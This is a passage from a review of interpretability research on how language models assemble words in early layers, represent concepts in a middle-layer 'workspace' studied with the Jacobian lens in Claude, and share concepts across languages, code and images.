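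In earlier work, Kaplan and colleagues described the MLP as retrieving a stored word. In their experiments, removing the few MLP updates that matched the full word cut recovery of words such as "eat|ing" from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates had almost no effect. Busigin and Pinter instead describe a continuous transformation, because the match improved smoothly as they scaled the MLP's output up from zero. But scaling a retrieved vector could also improve the match smoothly, so this result doesn't rule out retrieval. Varying the MLP's input gradually would be a better test.

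### From a name to what the model knows about it

To complete "Beats Music is owned by", a model needs to combine the tokens of the name and then connect the name to Apple. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied about 1,200 such prompts each for GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using only prompts that the model completed correctly.

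Researchers applied the logit lens to the last token of each subject and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. After removing common words, they measured what share also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the share was about 4% for the average of the subject's token embeddings, and close to 50% for the vector at the subject's last token in the later layers. For "Iron Man", the tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".

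This gain in related information is called subject enrichment, and most of it came from the MLPs. Zeroing the MLP updates at the subject's last token for ten consecutive early layers cut the rate by about 88%, while zeroing the attention updates cut it by less than 30%. Enrichment also affected the answer. When the researchers made later attention heads read an early version of the subject's vector, they recovered the correct answer up to 50% less often.

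The rate measures association more than factual knowledge. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Part of the increase with depth may arise because the lens is less reliable in early layers.

### Does aggregation finish before the middle stage?

The answer depends heavily on what researchers measure.

| Measure | Model | Depth | Source |
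|---|---|---|---|
| Patching closes 80% of the gap, two pieces | Llama 2 7B, 32 layers | Layer 2 | Busigin and Pinter |
| Patching closes 80% of the gap, six pieces | Llama 2 7B | Layer 6 | Busigin and Pinter |
| Model repeats a split word from one vector | Llama 2 7B | Best at layers 5 to 7 | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Classifier separates words from nonwords | Llama 2 7B | Best at layer 13 | Kaplan and colleagues |
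| Last piece matches the whole word's embedding | Llama 2 7B | Best around layer 15 | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Patching closes 80% of the gap, four pieces | GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | Layer 17 | Busigin and Pinter |
| Subject's vector matches related words | GPT-2 XL | Rises throughout | Geva and colleagues |

The Llama 2 results, which range from layer 2 to layer 15, measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Patching the stream at layer 2 shows that it already contains enough information for later layers to complete the word, but not that the vector already resembles the finished word. The outcome therefore seems largely settled within a few layers, while the word's representation continues to develop for another ten or so. A linear probe supports the claim that the outcome is settled early. From the vector at layer 2, Busigin and Pinter predicted whether a split would end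 up among the most or the least successful fifth, scoring 0.94 where 0.5 is chance.

Subject enrichment is harder to assign to the input stage. It builds directly on the assembled name, but in GPT-2 XL it continues well past the middle of the network. If the input stage ends once the model has identified the word or name, most enrichment belongs to the middle stage.

### Phrases

It is less clear how far aggregation extends beyond words and names. The neurons for "social security" suggest that it covers at least some fixed phrases. Feucht and colleagues tried to list a model's whole implicit vocabulary by scoring every sequence of tokens in 500 Wikipedia articles. A sequence scored highly if the probes quickly became worse at identifying the tokens inside it but not those just outside.

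Feucht and colleagues recovered about 1,800 sequences from Llama 2 7B and about 900 from Llama 3 8B. Split words and named entities made up 44.9% of the Llama 2 sequences but only 5% of the Llama 3 sequences. Llama 3 has four times as many tokens in its vocabulary, so fewer words need assembly, and the researchers suggest that its implicit vocabulary consists more of longer expressions. Its list does include "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". But the method found less than 2% of the split words in the text for either model, and some high-scoring sequences, such as "by per capita income", don't look like units of meaning, so the results are weak evidence about how many phrases a model treats as one item.

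Busigin and Pinter's comparison also leaves this question open. They found that early attention affects ordinary pairs like "the cat" much less than it affects split words, but "the cat" has no meaning beyond that of its separate words. The same experiment on idioms and compound terms would be more informative.

### Misspelt and oddly split words

A typing error usually changes how the tokenizer splits a word. Kaplan and colleagues swapped, deleted or inserted one character in single-token words and found that Llama 2 7B recovered the intended word about 40% of the time, half the rate for correctly spelt words that had been split into several tokens. The corrections may draw on the sentence as well as the letters. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) suggests that the attention heads involved use wide context rather than focusing on particular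 tokens. It also reports that Gemma 2 has some especially influential heads of this kind in its earliest layers, while the Llama 3 family and Qwen 2.5 do not.

Llama 2 7B can fail on a correctly spelled word even when the word is divided sensibly. It handles "sh|own" almost as well as the intact word (0.96) but fails on the grammatical split, "show|n" (0.29). After "show|n", its top prediction is "ights", as though the "n" had begun the word "nights". Perhaps a single letter like "n" too often begins another word. The tokenizer would not normally produce these splits, so we can infer little from them about how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

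The most extreme case is text split into single characters. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models multiple-choice questions in this form. They counted an original token as recovered if it was among the five closest matches to the vector at any character. At the best layer, recovery ranged from 51 to 97%. Removing the recovered words' directions from the stream, starting in an early layer, substantially lowered accuracy, so the models seem to rely on the rebuilt words. Blocking attention in the first five layers between characters of the same word reduced recovery.

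Recovering more words doesn't necessarily mean a model loses less accuracy, however. Qwen 2.5 7B recovered only 51 to 55% of tokens and lost 2 to 9 percentage points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered 56 to 71% and lost more than 30 points. Timing may explain part of Llama's loss, because it recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest much later. Removing the early ones damaged its answers badly, but removing words from the later layers had little effect, apparently because the model had already done most of the processing that required them.

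## What do the middle layers represent?

Once the early layers have assembled words and names, the residual stream can carry information unrelated to the current token or the next one. In one experiment, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. They read the stream at "ook", a piece of "crookedly", with a refined version of the logit lens. In the middle layers, the top tokens included "fruit", "imagine" and "orange". In the last few layers, "edly", the next piece of the word, replaced them.

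The experiment comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness, but the study is about function and takes no position on whether a model experiences anything.

### Correcting for the layers still to come

Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first estimates what the remaining layers typically do to an intermediate vector. Suppose someone slightly changes one number in the stream at layer l. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final vector at the same position and, through attention, at later positions. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each number in the final vector changes per unit of change in each number at layer l. Gurnee and colleagues average it over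 a thousand passages of 128 tokens:

`J_l = average of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t`

Here t is the position of the change and t' is the same position or any later one. The lens then reads a vector as

`lens(h_l) = softmax(U norm(J_l h_l))`

where U is the unembedding and norm is the final layer norm. If `J_l` left every vector unchanged, this would be the ordinary logit lens.

In the two-dimensional toy model, suppose the layers after layer l usually swap the two coordinates. For the vector (0, 1), the logit lens gives Rome the highest score. The J-lens first swaps the coordinates to get (1, 0), so it gives Paris the highest score.

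Averaging separates a concept from its use in one particular sentence. In "The capital of France is", strengthening the representation of France raises the score of "Paris". In a sentence about money, it might raise "euro" instead, and in one about speech, "French". Averaging over many unrelated passages dilutes these context-dependent effects. If the method works, it leaves a general tendency to output "France" or something close to it.

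To test the method, the researchers wrote six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens on all six sets. Removing the J-lens direction for the concept also changed the output about twice as much on multi-hop questions, which require combining facts. The tuned lens tends to give the answer early because it is trained to match the model's final prediction. On a question about the colour of Mars, it gives "red" from layer 38 onwards, while the J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red".

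Anthropic also published invited responses to the study in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens on these tests. Most of the J-lens's measured improvement therefore comes from counting effects on later tokens, which the logit lens ignores.

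### From lens vectors to the J-space

Each row of `U J_l` is a lens vector, a direction in the stream at layer l that corresponds to one token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a large enough combination of lens vectors could reproduce almost any vector in the stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors formed by adding a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights.

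In the toy model's final layer, the lens vectors are the rows of U. If the limit is one vector, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin, one each for Paris, Rome and cat. The closest point to (2, 1) on any of them is (2, 0), on the Paris ray, so (2, 0) is the J-space component of (2, 1), and the remaining (0, 1) lies outside the J-space. The component accounts for four-fifths of the vector's squared length, a far larger share than the researchers found in Claude.

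### Sensory, workspace and motor layers

Gurnee and colleagues divide the layers into three bands, which they call sensory, workspace and motor. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by depth, so "layer 38" means 38% of the way through the model. The workspace runs from about layer 38 to about layer 92.

Comparing the lens vectors of different layers using centered kernel alignment revealed three blocks of layers. The boundaries between blocks were more gradual in some models, and sampling only some layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. Four other measures change at similar depths.

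| Measure | Sensory | Workspace | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top lens tokens include the model's next-token prediction | Near zero for most layers | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis of the lens scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence of the top lens token across nearby positions | Near chance | Highest | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the lens vectors span | Small | Rises sharply | Rises again |

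Excess kurtosis is high when a few tokens score far above the others, and close to zero when the scores look like random noise. Early readouts are therefore mostly noise, while in the workspace a few tokens stand out. These tokens tend to keep the highest scores for several positions, as you would expect if they represented a topic rather than a prediction of the next word.

The boundary between workspace and motor layers is less clear. Next-token accuracy rises through the workspace before it jumps, and the researchers acknowledge that they placed this boundary partly after seeing the results. Lad and colleagues' third stage, in which the model forms candidate next tokens, begins roughly halfway through a model, well inside the workspace. The two accounts are compatible if layers in the second half still compute with concepts while beginning to favour particular output tokens.

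### What happens to a blend of two countries?

All these measures rely on the lens, so noise in the first third of the model might only mean that the lens works badly there. To look for a change without using it, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model deliberately ambiguous inputs. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

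`e = (1 - α) e_B + α e_A`

They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, and varied α from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured where the resulting vector h lay along the line between the vectors for the two unmixed inputs, which can be written as

`share = (h - h_B) · (h_A - h_B) / |h_A - h_B|²`

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, it rose smoothly with α. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly at a threshold, so the model rarely represented a blend of the two countries.

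This is good evidence that something changes at about this depth, although not at a single layer. The range of α over which the share rose from 10% to 90% narrowed steeply between about layers 21 and 42. Gurnee and colleagues also cite Janiak and colleagues, who found that middle-layer vectors stay stable as an input changes gradually, then shift abruptly.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggested presenting inputs exactly at the threshold and checking whether the results fall into two clusters. The results did form two clusters, and the J-space component separated earlier than the rest of the vector. However, the clusters add little to the evidence from the abrupt switch, because if each sentence has a slightly different threshold, the same mixture will be above the threshold for some sentences and below it for others, which automatically produces two clusters.

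The experiment also suggests that the sensory band is not empty. For unmixed country names, the right country began to appear in the J-lens after only a few layers. Kaplan and colleagues also found that Llama 2 7B repeated split words best when given vectors from about a fifth of the way through the model. Later layers can evidently turn some early vectors into words, so the J-lens probably misses part of what the early layers represent. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the J-lens finds almost no readable content in the sensory band because little is there or because the lens misses it.

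### Twenty-five vectors, far fewer ideas

To estimate how much the J-space holds at once, the researchers approximated the stream by adding lens vectors one at a time, stopping when the next one improved the approximation less than a vector from a random set would. The median count was near zero in the early layers and about 25 throughout the workspace. Together, these vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the stream beyond what random vectors explained. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, explains that this 10% is a share of variance, not of the model's dimensions or of information.

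A count of 25 vectors does not mean 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were among the top 25 lens tokens at any one position across all the workspace layers, and only one or two at a single layer. When the 80 words on a list all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared in the readout within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The readout seems to represent the category through many of its members. If the list then switched from animals to colours, the animals mostly disappeared after a single colour. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the workspace's contents may be best understood as one overall context rather than dozens of independent items.

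### A small part with a large effect

On the running prompt, "The capital of France is", an experimenter can swap the J-space representation of France for China's. The experimenter measures how strongly the stream points along each country's lens vector, then exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything else unchanged. Claude then answers "Beijing". The same swap changes Claude's answer to Chinese when the prompt asks for the language of France, and to Asia when it asks for the continent, so several computations use the same representation.

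These swaps often fail. They produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked but none of the 48 number swaps did. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens vectors for number words may not match the representations it uses.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a more demanding test of whether the J-space component of a concept matters more than the rest of its representation. They obtained concept vectors without the lens, by averaging the stream after prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. Only 6 to 7% of a typical vector's variance was in the J-space. They then asked Claude to think of an item in a category and name it, and swapped one item for another using either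 the J-space component of each vector or the remainder, scaled to the same size. The new item entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space component and 5% with the remainder.

That result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions that lead the model to say particular words. Unspoken steps are more informative. For example, to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model must identify a spider without writing the word. On 90 questions of this kind, swapping the J-space component of the unspoken step changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. When the researchers also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder worked only 6% of the time. Most of the remainder's influence therefore seems to pass through the J-space at later layers.

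The weights also give lens vectors unusual influence. In the workspace, the next layer's MLP amplifies a lens vector up to about ten times as much as a random direction. Some extra amplification is expected, since lens vectors are selected for their effect on later computation. The researchers also found a small group of attention heads that copy lens vectors from one position to another. Removing these heads changed the top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, but Claude's success rate at naming a concept the researchers had added to its residual stream fell from 54% to 9%.

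Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "broadcasting". In another commentary, Butlin and colleagues object that in the original workspace theory, broadcasting sends information to a set of specialised modules. The study doesn't show that Claude has such modules, so the word may imply more organisation than the evidence supports.

### Fourteen tasks without the J-space

If the J-space holds intermediate results, removing it should hurt performance more on tasks that need those results than on tasks that don't. The researchers removed the stream's component along each of the ten most active lens vectors, at every position and over a range of layers. They kept the components for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens so as not to delete the immediate answer. A "heavy" ablation covered more layers than a "light" one.

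| Little or no loss, even under heavy ablation | Well below the smaller, intact Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Classifying sentiment | Multi-hop reasoning |
| Extracting an answer from a passage (SQuAD) | Translation |
| MMLU multiple choice | Summarisation |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Completing analogies |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
| | Answering trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
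| | Writing sonnets |

On multi-hop questions, heavy ablation reduced accuracy from nearly perfect to near zero. Most predictions on ordinary text changed much less. The ablated model remained fluent, but sometimes gave a generic continuation where the intact model had inferred something specific about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

The tasks that survive the ablation mostly require choosing among a few options or copying from a passage, while the others require writing something new. The ablation might therefore damage writing more than reasoning, especially since each lens vector corresponds to a word the model might write. TriviaQA gives some reason to suspect this, because answering a trivia question is largely recall, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve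 the J-space.

On the GSM8K maths problems, the ablation reduced Claude's accuracy much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. A written solution contains far more text, so an ablation that mainly damaged writing should have reduced accuracy more on written solutions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them internally. This comparison is better evidence for internal reasoning than the layer-deletion studies provide, because it tests the same problems with and without written steps.

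### What fills the rest of the stream?

Most of what the middle layers represent lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues examined these representations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the stream into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. At most about 15% of the features were closely aligned with the J-space, not counting those that simply promote the next token. The least aligned features mostly represented syntax and bookkeeping. One tracked the variable in a countdown loop in a program, and another tracked the first digit of a page range in a citation.

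Claude can use information that doesn't appear in the J-lens. When it continues a passage with fixed-width lines, it has to track line length to know where to break, but no numbers appear in the J-lens. If researchers ask how long a line is, numbers do appear, and swapping those in the forties for those in the sixties changes the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap doesn't change where Claude breaks lines when it is only continuing the text. Similarly, after a swap from Spanish to French, Claude names Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, but it still continues the passage in fluent Spanish.

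The J-space part of the stream can represent something different from the rest. When the researchers told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose in the J-lens, but the output of a probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly changed. Across four such properties, including verb tense and capitalisation, real examples shifted the corresponding probe's output by three to six standard deviations, while instructions to imagine the property shifted it by no more than about one.

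### Rules that carry over to new words

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found evidence of abstraction in the middle layers without using the J-lens. They wrote short sequences that follow rules such as ABBA ("cat dog dog cat", "oil pig pig oil"), using two vocabularies with no words in common. They trained a probe on sequences from one vocabulary to recognise the rule from a layer's update to the stream, then tested it on sequences from the other.

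In Qwen3 8B, this transfer worked best in the middle layers, where a probe for the visible token did worse. The vectors for the two vocabularies also became more similar around the same depth. Zhang and colleagues report the same broad pattern in five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families.

These results support the idea that middle layers compute relations that don't depend on particular words. But both probes read the layers' updates to the residual stream, so the weaker result for token identity shows only that middle layers add less information about the token. The stream may still contain information about it from earlier layers. The probes also don't show that the model uses the rule.

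The researchers scored each attention head by how much information it carries only in combination with other heads. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the middle layers. To test their causal role, the researchers removed them from Gemma 3 12B, which reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did. Removing the lowest-scoring heads reduced accuracy the least. The scores came from only ten GSM8K questions, so it is unclear how well they would generalize to other kinds of text.

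Studies disagree on how intrinsic dimension changes in the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues found that it falls and interpreted this as a sign of compact, abstract representations. Kowshik and Loftus described a peak instead, as did Cheng and colleagues, and both groups also associated it with abstraction. Zhang and colleagues took their vectors from solutions to grade-school maths problems, a narrow kind of text, which may explain the difference. Until someone compares the measurements on the same models and text, neither a rise nor a fall is strong evidence of abstraction.

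### Concepts without a token of their own

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can identify only concepts that have a single-token name. For "photosynthesis", the closest available match is "phot". To get around this limit, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that end just before the word would naturally appear, then averaged the model's vectors at the end of those passages and adjusted for what all the words had in common.

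In a comparison on 126 questions with hidden steps whose names were one to four tokens long, the J-lens got much worse as the names got longer, while the template lens performed about equally well at every length. Swapping Tchaikovsky's template for Beethoven's changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer too early.

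Neither lens shows how concepts are related. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whether the model represents a spider as having eight legs or represents all three concepts at once without connecting them.

### Does the pattern hold outside Claude?

*J-Space* reports a demonstration on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. Given "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, then "legs" and "claws" at later layers. The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. The demonstration covered only one prompt and did not test whether the model used the representation.

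Nanda and two collaborators attempted a broader replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They computed the J-lens from only 25 passages. Swapping lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on the model's reports of what it was thinking of, and instructions to hold a concept in mind had a moderate effect on the lens readout. The layers again formed blocks, but less cleanly than in Claude. The workspace looked like two or three overlapping blocks, bringing the model's total to four or five.

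Some Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary stand for whole phrases, and these also hinted at concepts that English tokens may miss. Tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the J-lens on ambiguous sentences, such as puns and isolated lines of verse. When the researchers suppressed the directions for these tokens, the model recognised the puns and wordplay less often. Nanda calls these results preliminary, and the test used only a few hand-picked prompts.

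The experiments on hidden reasoning steps did not replicate well in Qwen. Those on arithmetic and planned rhymes failed, which Nanda says could be due to experimenter error or a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the hidden step. In Claude, swaps of the hidden step took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, as expected if the model works out that step first. Nanda suspects the questions for Qwen were too easy. If the vectors for France and Paris are closely related, the model might get from "the country that makes champagne" to "Paris" without identifying France as a separate step. Nanda is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a shared format, but not by every detail of the layer bands.

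## Do the middle layers use one representation for every language?

If the middle layers work with concepts, sentences with the same meaning should have similar representations there, whether they are in French, Hindi or Chinese. Researchers who accept this still disagree about what form the concepts take. Some think the middle stage is language-neutral, while others think it works in something close to the model's dominant language, usually English, so that the early layers in effect translate into that language and the late layers translate back.

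People on both sides often merge three claims: that the vectors for a French word and its Chinese translation are similar, that the model can use them interchangeably, and that the model performs equally well in both languages. But similar vectors aren't always interchangeable, since they can be similar in ways the model never uses, and a model that shares concepts across languages can still read or write one of those languages badly.

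### English before Chinese

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, were the first to describe three phases in this setting. They studied Llama 2, whose training text is about 90% English. A typical prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate. The researchers chose Chinese words that, like their English translations, are single tokens, so the logit lens directly gives the probability of each word.

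In the largest Llama 2 model, which has 80 layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in layers 1 to 40. The English word dominated in layers 41 to 70, although the prompt asked for a translation from French to Chinese. The Chinese word dominated only in the last ten layers. The same order appeared in the smaller Llama 2 models and in a task where the model fills in a missing word.

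Wendler and colleagues also measured token energy, which estimates how much of a vector lies in the directions that the unembedding reads. Token energy stayed low, at around 20%, throughout the English phase, and rose to 30% only when Chinese replaced English. Most of the middle-layer vector was therefore something other than an English output word, which is why they resist the conclusion that the model translates into English and then works from there.

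A toy example shows how a language-neutral vector can look English. Let the first coordinate represent the concept of a flower and the second represent language, with negative values for English and positive values for Chinese. Suppose the unembedding row for "flower" is (0.9, -0.4) and the row for the Chinese word is (0.5, 0.9). A vector that contains only the concept, (1, 0), scores 0.9 for "flower" and 0.5 for the Chinese word, so the lens decodes it as English even though its language coordinate is zero. If the late layers then add (0, 1), the scores become 0.5 and 1.4, and the Chinese word ranks first. The example only requires English tokens to lie closer to the concept, which is plausible for a model that learned most of its concepts from English text.

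Wendler and colleagues conclude that Llama 2's internal common language consists of concepts, but that these are biased towards English. Tokenization may contribute to the bias. When the task was only to repeat a word, the probability of the English word still rose before that of the German, French or Russian word, but the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones.

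### The dominant language need not be English

A stronger test is to compare models with different dominant languages. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and Llama 3 with Baichuan 2, trained mainly on Chinese, and BLOOM, trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages. They applied the logit lens to ordinary Wikipedia sentences and estimated which language each layer's top tokens belonged to.

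When the Llama models processed Chinese text, English dominated the intermediate layers and Chinese dominated only the final ones. The reverse happened in Baichuan 2, where English text passed through layers closer to Chinese. BLOOM had no clear dominant language in its intermediate layers, where the top tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning.

BLOOM is the most informative case because the same researchers also measured similarity without the lens. They took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations, computed the cosine similarity between each pair's vectors at every layer, and subtracted the average similarity of sentences that weren't translations of each other. Translations were more similar than this baseline in all four models, most clearly in the middle layers. So BLOOM appears to have a shared space without a pivot language, although a dominant language,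 when there is one, seems to bring the shared space closer to itself.

Other researchers describe the middle stage as more fully English. Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, classified each layer's decoded tokens as English or not, and proposed that models understand a question in its own language, solve it in English and answer in the original language. They also found some non-English tokens in the middle layers. In Mistral, language-specific neurons became rarer in the attention parts of these layers but not in the MLPs, so they divided the stage into reasoning in English and retrieving knowledge in several languages. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, also used the logit lens and found that models choose meaningful words using representations close to English. For instance, they checked whether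 "vegetables" appears inside Llama 3.1 70B before it writes the Dutch word "groenten".

### How much depends on the probe

Most of the evidence that the middle layers work in English comes from the logit lens, which can detect only what the unembedding can decode. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied different probes to the same internal vectors, across up to 12 models and 27 languages, and found that the language identified changed with the probe.

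One probe decodes a short continuation from an intermediate layer through the logit lens and identifies its language. It assigned a lot of probability to English. Using the tuned lens instead shifted the estimate towards the language of the task, as expected, because the tuned lens learns to imitate the final layer. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it for this reason. A third probe doesn't use the vocabulary. For each layer, it fits one cluster per language to vectors from text in that language, then finds which cluster a new vector most resembles. This probe found less English and earlier mixing of languages.

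The gap between the two methods was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. Between half and three-quarters of the way through the model, decoding still showed a strong English signal, while the clusters already favoured the task's language. In Apertus, the most multilingual of the main models, the two methods gave more similar results, and both showed little English.

The cluster probe may place a middle-layer vector in the French cluster because a trace of a French prompt persists in the residual stream, even if the computation there doesn't involve French. All these probes divide their probability among a list of languages with no option for "none", so an even spread could mean a neutral representation or a mixture of several languages. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the probes reveal different aspects of multilingual processing and don't identify a single internal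 language.

### Swapping concepts between languages

Patching avoids part of this problem because it tests what the model does with a vector, whatever language the vector appears to be in. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B a source prompt to translate the word for "book" from German into Italian, and a target prompt to translate the word for "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the vector at the source prompt's last token, one layer at a time, into the same place in the target prompt.

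| Layer patched (of 0 to 31) | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the first row, the patch has no visible effect because later layers can still get the necessary information from the rest of the target prompt. By layer 12, the vector encodes the instruction to answer in Italian but not the word to translate. From around layer 16, it also encodes the concept. In the middle row, the model outputs the target concept in the source language, which shows that it can change the output language while keeping the concept.

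This alone doesn't prove that the concept is language-neutral. The model might instead hold a specifically German "book" and apply a German-to-Italian mapping. To decide between these, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for one concept across several languages. If each vector is roughly

`h = concept + language`

with the two parts in separate directions, averaging keeps the concept and blends only the language part. If concept and language are entangled, the average should be a muddle that the model cannot use. They inserted the average at the word to be translated, and the model translated it better than before. The result held in six other models, including Llama 3 8B, Aya 23 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Models could also write a definition of the concept from its averaged vector.

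This is the best evidence that concepts are interchangeable between languages, at least for single words that translate easily. The improvement may come from averaging away the ambiguities of individual words, since few words have the same set of meanings in every language. The finding that the language is settled before the concept is less general. Dumas and colleagues report that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when studying factual recall. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) points out that these experiments relied on word pairs translated by a language model. It uses pairs from human translations instead to follow how shared concepts develop during training.

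Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. All three versions used the same internal features for smallness and for the idea of an opposite, along with other features that track the language. When they replaced "opposite" with "synonym", or "small" with "hot", the answers changed accordingly in all three languages. English still had an advantage, because the shared features connected more directly to English output words.

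Steering, which adds a direction to the residual stream, is a looser test of the same idea. Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama 3's vectors for "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model was continuing Spanish or Chinese text. This changed the sentiment of the text about as well as a vector made from the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words, usually with little loss of fluency. Schut and colleagues found that English steering vectors worked better than ones from the language of the text. Both results require some shared representation, and the second also suggests that the shared space is closer to some languages than to others.

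### Code, arithmetic, images and sound

The semantic hub hypothesis holds that a model places any inputs with similar meanings close together, not just text in different languages. It is named after a theory that one region of the human brain combines information from sight, sound and other senses.

In arithmetic, the vector for "5+3" is closer to the vector for "two plus six", which has the same value, than to those for expressions with other values. It is also similar to the vector for "five plus three", though that could merely reflect similar embeddings for "5" and "five". Wu and colleagues then used English words to alter the models' computation. In sums such as "4=1+3", they added the difference between the vectors for "two" and "three" at the plus sign. At the most effective strength, the models wrote "4=1+2+1" or its equivalent more than 90% of the time. Because the models output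 the smaller number and then corrected for it, the English direction evidently affected the calculation and didn't just make a particular word more likely.

The evidence from code is more mixed. At commas in Python lists, Llama 2's middle layers favoured the English word "and" over "or" and "not". But "and" often follows a comma in English, so this may be a pattern learned from prose rather than an interpretation of the list. An experiment with Python's `range` function is more convincing. `range(end)` counts up from zero, while `range(start, end)` allows another starting point. Adding the direction from "end" to "start" just after the opening bracket made the model write the two-argument version in up to 67% of 159 cases.

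The test that best controls for shared words compares sentences with formal descriptions of their meaning. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the description records who sold the cake and who received it. Swapping the two names keeps the same words but describes a different event. The models' representations of sentences were closer to the correct description than to the swapped one, except in BLOOM, which did little better than chance. In the other models, the similarity therefore depends on who did what to whom, which a shared topic cannot explain.

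Models that also take images or audio showed the same tendency. Their representations of pictures and sounds were closer to those of the matching captions and labels than to those of other captions and labels. When the vision model LLaVA processed patches of pure colour, the closest token in the middle layers was the colour's name up to about 20% of the time. This is far above chance given the size of the vocabulary, but for most patches the closest token was not the colour's name.

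### Sixty-four sentences in four newer models

In *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, named after the idea that the language people speak shapes how they think, David Noel Ng (2026) compared how language and content affect the similarity of a model's representations. Ng wrote one sentence on each of eight topics, from photosynthesis to contract law, in eight languages, and measured the cosine similarity of all 2,016 pairs at every layer. The table below gives the post's averages for Qwen3.5 27B, with a last column added here for the difference from unrelated pairs.

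| Pair | Number of pairs | Mean similarity | Above unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content, different language | 224 | 0.902 | 0.073 |
| Same language, different content | 224 | 0.891 | 0.062 |
| Different language and content | 1,568 | 0.829 | |

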